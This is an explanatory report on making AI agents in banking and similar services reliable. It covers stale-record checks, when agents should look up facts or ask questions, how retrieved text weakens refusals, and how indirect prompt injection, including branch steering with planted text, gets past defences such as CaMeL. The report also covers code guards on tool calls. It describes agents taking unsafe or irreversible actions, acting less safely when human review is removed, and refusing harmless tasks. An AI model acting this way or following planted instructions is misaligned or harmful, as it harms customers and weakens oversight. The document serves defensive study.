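The software has to supply the version number, because language models sometimes miscopy it. When Zheng and colleagues used the number that the model had written in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. If the agent read version 17 but put 18 in its request, and another edit then raised the record to 18, the numbers matched and the write went through. When the software used the number it had recorded at the time of reading, no unsafe writes occurred in the same test. All the models tested were small,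 and larger ones may copy numbers more reliably, but there is no reason to depend on that.

Version checks also refuse many writes that would have been safe. In the experiment, they blocked 80% of the writes that followed a harmless change, such as an update to an audit field. The database can instead check the relevant facts directly, for example that the account is open and has no pending disputes. This blocked no safe writes and, for the conditions that Zheng and colleagues had listed, allowed no unsafe ones. But it failed in all five of their extra cases, where the danger was something they had left off the list. A version check caught three of the five, because those changes had altered the same record.

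The other two changes were in different tables, where neither check could detect them. The credit card example has the same weakness if the bank stores disputes separately from accounts. The husband's dispute then leaves the account at version 17, so the database closes the account despite the dispute. To prevent this, the bank's software can raise the account's version whenever someone files a dispute. It can also lock the account record while it adds a dispute or checks for one. In a test on a similar pair of tables, locking prevented every unsafe deletion.

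An agent may repeat an unsafe request after it has been refused. When Zheng and colleagues told models only that the version had changed and showed them a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models repeated the request 48% of the time. The rate fell to 1.6% when the models received the current record and the name of the condition that had failed.

A version check runs only when the agent writes to the database, so it can't catch statements based on out-of-date information, such as a promise of a refund. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports a similar problem in systems with several agents. One agent read a support ticket, made a decision and passed it to the next agent without writing anything, so the software didn't detect that the ticket had changed in the meantime.

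### What each safeguard costs and misses

Operators can also put expiry dates on information, reread it before a write or arrange for notices when it changes.

| Safeguard | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Very little to run, but someone must choose the period, and the agent discards facts that are still true | Any change before the date |
| Rereading before a write | One more read for each write | A change between the second reading and the write |
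| Change notice | Software that links each reading to its source and watches the source | Changes by a route that nobody watches, and conclusions already drawn |
| Version check | A fraction of a millisecond, plus repeated work after harmless changes | Changes in other records, and anything the agent only says |

Rereading a record just before writing to it usually works, but it can miss a change made between the two steps. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately placed a change in that gap, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, exactly as many as with no check. When other programs changed the records at random times, at most 0.2% were unsafe, because the gap lasted only a moment. To keep the gap that short, ordinary software must reread the record immediately before the write. If the model rereads it and then spends three minutes on its reply, most of the benefit is lost. The software must also read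 from the main database, since a copy may be out of date.

For an action that is hard to reverse, such as closing an account, a bank should use a version check and list the conditions that matter most. Before the agent makes a statement about a balance or a refund, rereading the record is better, because there is no write for a version check to reject. Change notices are worth the overhead mainly in long conversations or when several agents work on the same records.

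Rereading, change notices and version checks all compare the agent's copy with its source. Amazon's wiki page would have passed all three, because the copy was accurate but the source was out of date. An expiry date might have flagged the page, since a page can expire even if no one has noticed that it is wrong.

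## Why do agents act when they should look or ask first?

In the lost-wallet example, an agent that never opens a card's transaction history may freeze the card when it should cancel it. The bank's records are complete and up to date, so the agent needs only one more read action. A lookup or a question to the user would prevent mistakes like this.

### Facts never read and facts overlooked

Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, define when an agent is ready to write. The context c is ready for a proposed write w, or ActionReady(c, w), if both of these conditions hold:

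- c shows what the tool can do, which argument values to use and which constraints apply
- nothing in w contradicts what c shows

In one example, a user asks a shopping assistant to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the cart already holds three other items from earlier browsing. An agent that places the order without opening the cart buys those too. Its context was incomplete because it never checked what was in the cart. If the agent had listed the cart's contents earlier and then ordered everything anyway, it would have overlooked a fact it already had.

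To estimate how common each problem is, Jiang and colleagues randomly sampled 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, from each of two tests. AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, such as email and shopping, and ALFWorld describes household chores in text.

| Main cause of failure | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Fact never acquired | 11 | 8 |
| Fact seen but overlooked | 10 | 20 |
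| Other | 9 | 2 |

These counts are rough. With 11 out of 30, the true share could be anywhere from about 22% to 54%, so the sample can't show which problem is more common on AppWorld. Claude Opus 4.6, another language model, labelled the AppWorld runs, and a simple program labelled the ALFWorld runs. The program's "overlooked" group includes agents that picked up an object but never washed or heated it as instructed, which looks more like forgetting a step. The sample also leaves out successful runs, where the agent may have made a lucky guess.

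Two patterns recur when agents act without facts they never looked up. In one, the agent finds a note or a document, assumes it knows what is inside, and writes code for a format it has never seen. In the other, it doesn't look beyond the tools it already knows. For example, an agent that has to delete a payment card from all of a user's apps deletes it from one and assumes no other app has stored it. In both, the agent is confident enough to act without looking, although nothing it has seen justifies that confidence.

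Overlooked facts need a different remedy, since the agent has already read them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents tend to miss a fact they read many steps earlier, or one buried in a long response full of irrelevant fields. The software has to show the agent the fact again just before the write.

### A check before every write

ACCORD is a system that tries to fix both problems. Whenever the main agent proposes a write, the software pauses it and calls a second agent, the grounding agent. On AppWorld, this agent goes through four steps:

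1. It rereads the record of the run for facts that bear on this particular write.
2. If a fact is missing, it fetches it with read-only calls. The software blocks any write it attempts.
3. It compares the proposed write with these facts and with every constraint in the user's instruction.
4. It approves the write, or rejects it and tells the main agent what to look at. The main agent then makes a new proposal.

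The software identifies writes on AppWorld by the type of web request, so nobody has to list them by hand. The main agent receives two extra instructions: to inspect content instead of guessing it, and to explore the apps before starting the task.

The table gives the percentage of AppWorld tasks that GPT-5-mini completed with different parts of the system. In the self-critique version, the agent reviewed its own proposed writes without making any new checks.

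| Set-up | Ordinary tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 63.7 | 42.0 |
| Self-critique | 60.1 | 40.1 |
| Instruction to inspect content | 69.6 | 54.2 |
| Both instructions | 72.0 | 60.4 |
| Both instructions and grounding agent | 78.0 | 62.6 |

The full system raised the score on harder tasks from 42.0% to 62.6%, and the two instructions account for 18.4 of those 20.6 points. The grounding agent added only 2.2 points, or about nine of the 417 tasks, and some of that may be due to chance. It added six points on ordinary tasks. An operator could therefore start with the instructions, which require almost no extra resources.

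Self-critique made the agent slightly worse. The agent often rejected a sound action because of a false assumption about the apps, which it could not detect without a new read. The grounding agent may therefore pass on only evidence, not its own opinion.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, gained less from the full system because it had fewer failures left to fix. It went from 73.4% to 84.2% on the harder tasks and from 88.1% to 92.3% on the ordinary ones.

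The extra checks also take time and money. By the fifteenth write in a harder task, GPT-5-mini had made an average of 203 read calls with ACCORD and 123 without it. Every write also requires at least one more call to a language model.

ACCORD would need changes before a bank could rely on it. The grounding agent is instructed to approve a write if it can't tell whether the write is correct. After a set number of rejections in one task, the software lets further writes through regardless. These settings suit a test that rewards finished tasks, but for a permanent cancellation it would be safer to stop and bring in a person. The grounding agent also can't ask the user questions, so it could read the transactions on a lost card but couldn't find out whether the wallet had been found.

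### Recognising a risk and acting anyway

Some premature actions have nothing to do with missing facts. An agent may take an action that the same model would call dangerous if someone asked about it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured this gap with 328 records of agents taking risky actions with simulated tools. They turned each record into three tests:

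- Knowledge: the model reads a short description, such as an agent deleting files from a full disk without checking whether they matter, and says whether this is risky.
- Identification: the model reads the full record of the run and answers the same question.
- Execution: the model takes over the run just before the risky action and chooses what to do next.

Every model passed more than 98% of the knowledge tests. The average pass rate fell to 78% for identification and 13% for execution, and the best model acted safely in about a quarter of the execution tests.

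The design makes the gap look larger than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers kept only situations where some agent had already acted riskily, so the execution tests were hard. Every case in the other two tests was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Most of the models also date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

The most effective remedy was to have a second copy of the model review a general description of each proposed action and, if necessary, send it back with criticism. This check raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of safe runs from 18% to 80%, while safety instructions alone raised it to 55%. Self-critique failed on AppWorld, where the model lacked facts it needed, but here the danger was usually visible in the record.

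Agents may act too soon partly because of how they are trained. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that developers train models mainly to answer questions, with little guidance on when to ask one. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that all 19 open-weight models he tested had a "bias for action", typically acting at the first opportunity. In one task, the agent is asked to give a named patient "a larger dosage of Metformin now" and should look up the correct dose in the medical documents before changing anything.

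Plaut then trained four small models to prefer safer runs. This made them much safer, and 84% of the improvement remained after a second round of training for helpfulness. But across the versions he trained, the safer ones were consistently less helpful. The training data contained runs that scored well on both safety and helpfulness, in which the agent gathered information and then gave the user clear options without acting, but none of the training methods led the models to adopt that strategy.

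### When no safe way exists to do what the user asked

A careful agent can safely close a credit card account unless a dispute is pending. If one is, the agent has to explain the problem or suggest waiting instead. Current models are much worse at noticing when the request itself is unsafe.

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations. They started with 157 records of agents that had run into danger during ordinary tasks, cut each off at a critical decision and asked 20 models for the next step. They changed one detail at a time, such as how many people an action would affect, to produce 1,249 test items. A safe path exists if at least one available action both carries out the request and avoids the danger. The table gives the range of unsafe-action rates within two groups of models.

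| Models | Safe path exists | No safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| Other open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

When no safe path existed, the frontier models most often proposed an alternative, in 27% to 31% of cases. Most of their unsafe responses either carried out the request or gathered more information. Gathering information, though usually harmless, counted as unsafe here if it advanced a dangerous plan or failed to prevent the harm.

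Removing human oversight often led models to act unsafely. Shang and colleagues took 86 cases in which a model had acted safely and changed the scenario so that nobody would review the action before it took effect. The model then acted unsafely in 45 of them (52.3%). When they instead increased the number of people or things affected, only 14 of 78 safe cases became unsafe. In one example, models at first held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company, but sent the same data once the user had authorised the sharing in advance and was no longer available. An operator that removes a confirmation step to save time shouldn't expect the agent to become more careful to compensate.

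Three language models decided by majority vote whether an action was safe. A similar panel of five agreed with people on 79% of 84 actions in a validation exercise. The individual percentages are therefore approximate, but all 20 models tested were less safe when no safe path existed. The test also covers only the next step, so an agent that made a harmless lookup might still have done damage later.

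An agent can also recognise the problem too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat and told the user that the rebooking had failed, which left the user without a flight. Checking for a seat first would have shown that the agent should not cancel yet.

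The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single change means it should refuse or ask. To pass a pair, an agent must get both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. Software generated the tasks, but three reviewers each judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed.

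### When is a question worth asking?

An agent that asked about everything would avoid some of these mistakes, but customers would soon lose patience. A simple calculation can show when a question is worth the trouble. Let

- p be the chance that the action's preconditions hold
- L be the loss if they don't
- q be the cost of asking, including the user's time
- r be the share of errors that the answer removes.

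If the agent acts at once, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks first, it pays q and still makes the errors that the answer doesn't remove, for a total of q + (1 − r)(1 − p)L. Asking is better when the second total is smaller, which simplifies to

r(1 − p)L > q.

Suppose the agent is 95% sure it has the right account, a question costs £2 and the answer would remove every error. If a mistake would cost £400, asking saves 0.05 × £400 = £20 on average, so the agent should ask. If a mistake would cost £10, asking saves only 50p, so it should act without asking. The two options break even when a mistake would cost £40.

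A fixed confidence threshold works badly because actions with different stakes need different thresholds. With the same numbers, the agent should ask about the £400 action unless it is at least 99.5% sure, but 80% is enough for the £10 action. An agent that asks whenever it is less than 90% sure would take the £400 action without asking at 95% and ask unnecessarily about the £10 action at 85%.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this reasoning to work on the value of information by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. In the general version, the agent compares the best action it could choose after hearing the answer with the best one available now. A question is worthless if no answer would change the action, even if the agent would learn something. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two flights on the same airline that arrive at different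 times. Asking which airline the user prefers can't help the agent choose between them, but asking when the user needs to arrive can.

The rule also applies to looking things up. A read action often costs a fraction of a penny, so the agent should nearly always check a record that could resolve its uncertainty and save its questions for facts that only the user knows.

The rule suits only decisions that the operator leaves to the agent. A bank wouldn't want its agent to skip an identity check because the caller was 99% likely to be genuine. If the agent takes the £10 action at 95% confidence, the action is still unsafe by the definition used here, even though the bank has decided that an average loss of 50p is acceptable.

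### Overconfidence and wrong answers

The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of p. Suppose the true chance is 95% but the agent believes it is 99.9%. For the £400 action, the agent expects a question to save 40p and decides to act, when asking would save £20 on average. The agents that Jiang and colleagues describe are likely to make this error, because an agent that has assumed a fact has no reason to doubt it. Instead of relying on the agent's estimate, the operator can estimate p from past cases by checking how often the preconditions held when the agent proposed the same kind of action.

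A question is also worth less if the user may answer wrongly. If the answer removes only a tenth of the errors, asking about the £400 action saves 0.1 × 0.05 × £400 = £2, which only just covers the cost of the question. In an extreme case, such as the τ-Banking customer who falsely claims that the bank has approved a dispute, asking the customer again removes no errors, but checking the dispute record would remove them all.

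A wrong answer can even turn a correct action into a mistake, which the simple rule ignores. If this happens in a share s of the cases where the agent would have been right, the average benefit before the cost of asking is

r(1 − p)L − spL.

With p = 0.95, L = £400, r = 0.9 and s = 0.05, the answers prevent £18 of losses but cause £19, so asking would make things worse even if it were free. The agent was usually right before it asked, so there are far more correct actions to spoil than mistakes to fix. Huang and colleagues point out that the agent can also misuse a correct answer. When a user's answer contradicts the records, the agent should check further before it changes its plan.

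### Teaching agents to ask

Agents rarely ask questions on their own, and a good success rate can hide this. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that use images from the user's point of view to choose items on websites. Reviewers examined 78 successful runs by four models on ambiguous requests. In 69, the agent picked an item while at least two interpretations were still open. It had received a clarifying answer in only three. These agents chose the right item, but a customer who made the same request with a different item in mind would have got the wrong one.

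Telling a model to ask when in doubt doesn't reliably solve this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given such instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. For example, an agent that needs to know which of two cards a customer lost might only ask, "Could you tell me more about your card?"

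Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to ask only when it helps. From the same point in a conversation, their system ran several continuations in which the agent asked a particular question and several in which it carried on as it normally would. The value of the question is the difference in average results:

value of asking = average score after asking − average score without it.

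A small controller learned to predict the value of a question, while the agent learned to ask better questions and use the answers. The two have to learn together because that value changes as the agent improves. The trained system had the highest average score in all ten settings. It beat the best alternative by 13.2 percentage points on a travel-planning test and by 6.5 points on a test of spotting vague requests.

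An agent can also apply the value-of-information rule without any training. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model listed what the user might want, gave each possibility a probability and generated possible user replies to several questions. The agent asked the best question only if its expected benefit outweighed the burden of asking it. Across tasks that included choosing flights and diagnosing illnesses, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the probabilities came from the model, so an overconfident model would still ask too few questions.

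In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that prepared meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. After seeing examples of other users' preferences, the agent satisfied 56% to 59% of its own users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it did almost as well as an agent that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions. Most of the always-asking agent's questions therefore burdened the user with almost no benefit.

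More reasoning did not make ordinary agents ask more. In a separate question-answering test, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications when its reasoning effort was set above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the model used the extra effort to improve its answer rather than to consider whether it had understood the question. Raising the reasoning setting may therefore improve an agent's guesses without making it ask more often.

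When the simulated user could correct an answer afterwards, the value-of-information agent asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections. This makes sense for a draft email or a list of flights. It would also be reasonable to freeze a card this way, since the bank can undo that, but not to cancel one.

Asking questions prevents only some kinds of failure. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying an incomplete or ambiguous goal would raise the success rate by about 15 percentage points, though it would also use more tokens. But it would do little to stop agents from violating constraints. An agent that ignores a spending limit may still exceed it after asking what the customer wants to buy.

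The benefit of asking also depends on the quality of the questions. *LHAW* (2026), a test with deliberately incomplete instructions, flags agents that repeat a question, ask for something the user has already said, or ask three or more questions for little improvement. A bank could apply the same labels to its own conversations.

The bank would still have to find out how much a question burdens customers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used simulated users and set the penalty for a question themselves. Real customers may answer carelessly or leave, and the burden is probably greater for someone who has just lost a wallet than for someone planning a holiday. The bank could estimate it by adding one extra question to a random sample of low-risk conversations and counting how many more customers give up.

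## Can retrieved text itself make an agent behave unsafely?

Retrieval prevents many mistakes, but the text it adds to an agent's context can itself cause unsafe behavior. Models tend to refuse harmful requests less often when given documents, even if nobody has tampered with those documents. An attacker can also plant instructions in a document, hoping the agent will follow them.

### Fewer refusals once a model can search

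*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini and four small open-weights models, each on its own and as an agent that could search Wikipedia or the web. It also tested "uncensored" versions of the open-weights models, which lack much of the usual tendency to refuse. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks, such as spreading misinformation, that each model refused on one of the paper's four tests. The safety prompt told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer before replying.

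| Model | No search | Wikipedia search | Web search | Web search and safety prompt | Uncensored, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90 | 62 | 67 | 65 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82 | 65 | 62 | 79 | 58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88 | 63 | 61 | 79 | 24 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 | 57 | 57 | 55 | 46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75 | 68 | 57 | 73 | – |

The margins of error reach 12 points, but all five models refused less often when they could search. Yu and colleagues conclude that safety prompts fail to solve the problem, but in this test the prompt reversed most of the drop in refusals for three models and had no effect on the other two.

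Answers also became more stereotyped. On questions such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries, Gemma's score for avoiding stereotypes fell from 4.83 out of 5 without search to 2.22 with Wikipedia, below the 4.39 its uncensored version scored without search. Safety ratings for answers to harmful requests also fell, usually by less.

With Llama, most of the drop in safety came with the first retrieved document, and adding more documents and more rounds of searching made little difference. The researchers then improved the search queries, which raised the share of relevant documents found on a separate test from 16.8% to 49.7%. The agent's safety scores often rose slightly but stayed below those of the model without search. This is not very surprising, since better search helps a model answer a question but does little to help it decide whether to answer.

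Yu and colleagues measured the fall in refusals and safety ratings, but their two explanations for it are conjecture. Retrieved text may lead the model to treat its job as summarising information, so that it no longer considers whether to help at all. Or the agent's instructions to retrieve and answer may outweigh its safety instructions. The agents in the study received new instructions along with the documents, so the comparison can't show whether the instructions or the documents caused the change. Running the same agent with blank search results would help to separate their effects.

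The effect also seems limited to requests that a model should refuse. On 250 harmless prompts, Llama's safety rating was almost the same with web search as without.

### Does it matter what the documents contain?

An earlier experiment suggested that even harmless documents can make a model answer unsafely. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without the paragraphs and 9.2% with them. The rate was still 7.9% when the paragraphs were safe. In one case, a model turned a passage about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% with safe paragraphs, so a model can still refuse reliably when given documents.

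In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled the content directly. They asked five open-weights models 346 harmful questions under four conditions. The table gives the percentage each model answered correctly, so lower is safer.

| Model | No documents | Unrelated documents | Same topic, no answer | Answer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 74.9 |
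| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 41.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 0.9 | 18.8 | 90.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 3.2 | 12.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9 | 2.3 | 17.3 | 82.9 |

Three other models judged whether the answers were harmful. By that measure too, documents containing the answer were the most dangerous for every model tested, and unrelated documents were the least dangerous. Documents on the same topic made Qwen clearly more harmful than it was with no documents, but they made Phi only slightly more harmful and the other three tested models no worse. One of Qwen's answers stated that the documents lacked the information and then supplied it from memory.

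These results count against Yu and colleagues' claim that the effect is largely independent of what the agent retrieves. However, the figures for unrelated documents are low partly because models replied that the documents didn't contain the answer, and those models may still have been willing to give one.

All five models are small, and the researchers left out commercial ones because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the strongest 2026 models, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains in them.

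For a bank, the danger comes mainly from pages that are harmless on their own. Suppose a customer asks how to keep a transfer from triggering a report to the authorities. A model that refuses without retrieved text might answer once the bank's page on reporting thresholds is in its context. The bank should therefore test refusals with its own documents loaded and not rely on the developer's results for the model alone.

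### Instructions planted in a document

Security researchers call the deliberate version of this problem indirect prompt injection. An attacker writes instructions into a web page, email or database field and waits for an agent to read them. A bank's agent reads a lot of text written by outsiders, including uploaded files and the references senders attach to payments.

A language model's context holds instructions and data together as plain text, whereas ordinary software keeps its program separate from its data. Nothing reliably stops the model from treating a sentence in a retrieved document as a command. *PlanGuard* (2026) calls this context mixing and identifies it as the root cause of the weakness. The operator can't fix it by telling the model to ignore documents, because retrieval is of little value unless the text influences the answer, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026)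 points out.

If the agent can only write replies, a planted instruction can make it give the customer a false or offensive answer. The answer may do harm, but the customer can still question it. An agent with write access could send the customer's data to the attacker or make a payment before anyone reads its reply.

### Fixing the plan before reading

The main design defense is to have the agent decide what to do before it reads anything an attacker could have written. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and adds a check of the whole plan before it runs.

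Suppose a customer uploads an electricity bill and asks the agent to pay it. Under CaMeL, the request would go through these steps:

1. A planning model sees the request and the tool descriptions, but not the bill. It writes a short program that opens the bill, extracts the amount, finds the electricity company among the customer's saved payees and makes the payment.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs the amount, it passes the bill to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
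3. The software labels each value with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks these labels and allows or blocks the call.

An instruction hidden in the bill can't add a second payment, because the program already exists and the planning model never sees the bill. It also can't change the recipient, because the program takes the recipient from the saved payees. If the program took the account number from the bill instead, the fixed plan alone would not protect the customer, and a policy would have to block the payment.

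The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the wrong amount. It could also influence which branch of the program runs. If a plan includes the step "if the merchant has agreed, issue the refund", a forged message from the merchant may be enough to trigger the refund. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), and they demonstrated it with fake cookie notices that sent a browsing agent to an attacker's website.

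### Protection and cost

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents in which a coordinator passes work to specialists in areas such as banking and travel. It ran 949 attacks against each of five models and used no policies, so the results measure the effect of the fixed plan alone. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

All the remaining successful attacks happened when one agent copied retrieved text into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as a trusted request. The same could happen in a travel assistant with a separate agent for each domain. An extended version of CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool result, and no attack succeeded against it.

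CaMeL's protection substantially reduced task completion. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks without attacks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which suggests that the restriction hinders better planners less. In Foerster and colleagues' tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen, a CaMeL design kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

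Most of the failures occurred because an agent discovered partway through that its plan was missing a necessary step. In others, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a different one, and the program continued anyway. A bank's agent could make the same mistake by checking April's transactions for a dispute about March.

The newest models resist many planted instructions without CaMeL. In the same tests, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, but 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because the attacks were fixed in advance. In a large public competition where attackers could adapt, attacks succeeded at least some of the time against every frontier model tested. Fable 5 also refused many harmless tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, possibly because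 it recognised a security benchmark. Attacks succeeded only 2.1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but it completed only 28% of harmless tasks and probably often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions too.

### When the document contains the procedure

CaMeL's early results came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 tasks that all require it. Each task also contains a helpful third-party instruction, such as one on a checkout page to log in first. The table gives results for several defences, all using GPT-4o except Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to follow instructions from the user but not those in the data.

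| Defence | Tasks completed without attack (%) | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 37.8 |
| Marking untrusted text (Spotlighting) | 55.0 | 27.6 |
| Filtering out suspected instructions (PIGuard) | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Initial plan with checks on departures from it (DRIFT) | 30.0 | 0.8 |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0 | 9.0 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any of the four models tested, including GPT-4o. Training looks like the best compromise here, but the trained model let through 9% of attacks, which is too high for an agent that can move money. The same model had let through only 1.9% of attacks on AgentDojo. The agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, so the researchers told them not to. In a real service, some of those questions would probably have alerted the user to an attack.

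The agents in τ-Banking face a similar difficulty because they learn the bank's procedures, and even some of its tools, from retrieved documents. A planning model given only "please close my credit card account" isn't told that it has to check for pending disputes. *APEX* (2026) states more generally that designs isolating the planner can't express a task whose plan depends on what the agent reads.

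But unlike the instructions in AgentDyn, a bank's procedures come from the bank itself. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL already treats the output of some tools as trusted. The bank could therefore let the planning model search a store of approved procedures and send everything else, such as payment references, uploaded files and saved memories, to the quarantined model. After reading the procedure for closing an account, the planning model could write a program that makes the required checks and closes the account only if they all pass. The customer's records would determine which branch of the program runs, but couldn't add a new action.

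If an attacker gets a page into the store, CaMeL will offer no protection, because the planner will read that page as a genuine procedure. The bank would need to control who can add pages and keep the store in a separate search index, since a shared index could return a customer's upload next to an official rule. The software has to label text as trusted based on where it is stored, because an attacker can imitate official wording. Trusted pages can also be wrong, as Amazon's outdated wiki was.

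Sometimes the right procedure depends on untrusted text, such as a merchant's explanation of a disputed charge. The quarantined model could sort the explanation into one of a few fixed categories, each with its own procedure. Planted text might still cause it to choose the wrong category, but the agent would at least follow one of the bank's own procedures.

Conversation also complicates planning, because when a customer replies "the second one", the planner needs the list of options the agent offered, which may include text from payment references. The software could keep the list hidden and pass on only the position of the chosen item, but developers would have to handle many such cases. Fides, a related design that Foerster and colleagues describe, may suit conversation better because its planner chooses one step at a time while the contents of tool results stay hidden from it.

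None of the results above show how well an agent would do with trusted procedures and untrusted records. AgentDyn's zero is probably too pessimistic, because its instructions come from third parties. A more relevant test would plant text in τ-Banking's customer records and leave its procedures intact.

CaMeL also assumes that the user is trustworthy. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, but a bank's customer may be a thief or may falsely claim that the bank has approved a dispute. The planner would treat the claim as part of the request and could write a program that pays out the money, so the bank still needs its own limits on what a customer's request can trigger.

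## Which rules can be enforced outside the model?

A bank can set such limits with guards. A guard is ordinary code that inspects each tool call the model proposes and allows or blocks it. CaMeL's policies are guards against attackers, but guards can also stop mistakes an agent makes on its own.

### How a guard works

When the model writes a tool call, the software sends it to the guard first. The guard checks that the caller is authorized to take the action, that the arguments are valid and that the preconditions hold in the operator's live records. If every check passes, the tool runs. Otherwise nothing changes outside the conversation, and the model gets an error message, ideally with the reason.

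Suppose an airline lets its agent refund tickets bought in the last 30 days, up to £300, to customers who have passed an identity check. The guard could look like this:

```
check_refund(session, call):
    if session.verified_customer is empty:
        BLOCK "Check the customer's identity first."
    booking = live record for call.booking_id
    if booking is missing or booking.owner ≠ session.verified_customer:
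        BLOCK "This customer has no such booking."
    if today − booking.purchase_date > 30 days:
        BLOCK "The ticket is more than 30 days old."
    if call.amount > booking.fare_not_yet_refunded:
        BLOCK "The customer did not pay that much."
    if call.amount > £300:
        BLOCK "Refunds over £300 need a member of staff."
    ALLOW
```

A customer passes the identity check, and the agent proposes refunds on three of her bookings:

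| Proposed refund | Booking record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| £180 | Bought 12 days ago for £180 | Allowed |
| £90 | Bought 45 days ago for £90 | Blocked: more than 30 days old |
| £450 | Bought 3 days ago for £450 | Blocked: needs a member of staff |

The guard takes the purchase date from the booking record, even if the customer told the agent that she bought the second ticket last week. If the agent had skipped the identity check, the guard would have blocked all three refunds. The software itself must record which customer passed the check, since the model could otherwise fill in any name.

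Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a more general guard. It allows a call only if

(at least one permission covers it) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check fails for lack of data).

Under the last condition, the guard blocks the call if the booking has no purchase date. The rules are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The researchers proved that the guard allows a call only when these formal rules permit it, but the proof doesn't show that the rules match the company's written policy.

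A guard works better when it explains why it blocked a call. Sankar and colleagues tested five small and mid-sized Qwen models on airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ²-Bench. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks with no guard and 68.9% with a guard that gave no reasons, partly because they kept repeating blocked calls. When the guard named the broken rule and suggested a next step, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 and completion rose to 70.9%. The remaining difference from the unguarded agents could be due to chance.

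### Turning a written policy into code

Some rules are much easier to turn into code than others.

| Rule | What the guard needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refund no more than £300 | The amount in the call | The agent splits one refund into two |
| Close only the customer's own account | The identity check and the account record | The record is out of date |
| Offer a credit before a refund | A log of earlier tool calls | The agent makes the offer in words, and nothing enters the log |
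| Get the customer's agreement before cancelling | A record of the agreement, such as a button press | The customer agreed to something else |
| Never promise a refund that the policy rules out | Every reply, as well as every tool call | Code can't reliably interpret the wording |

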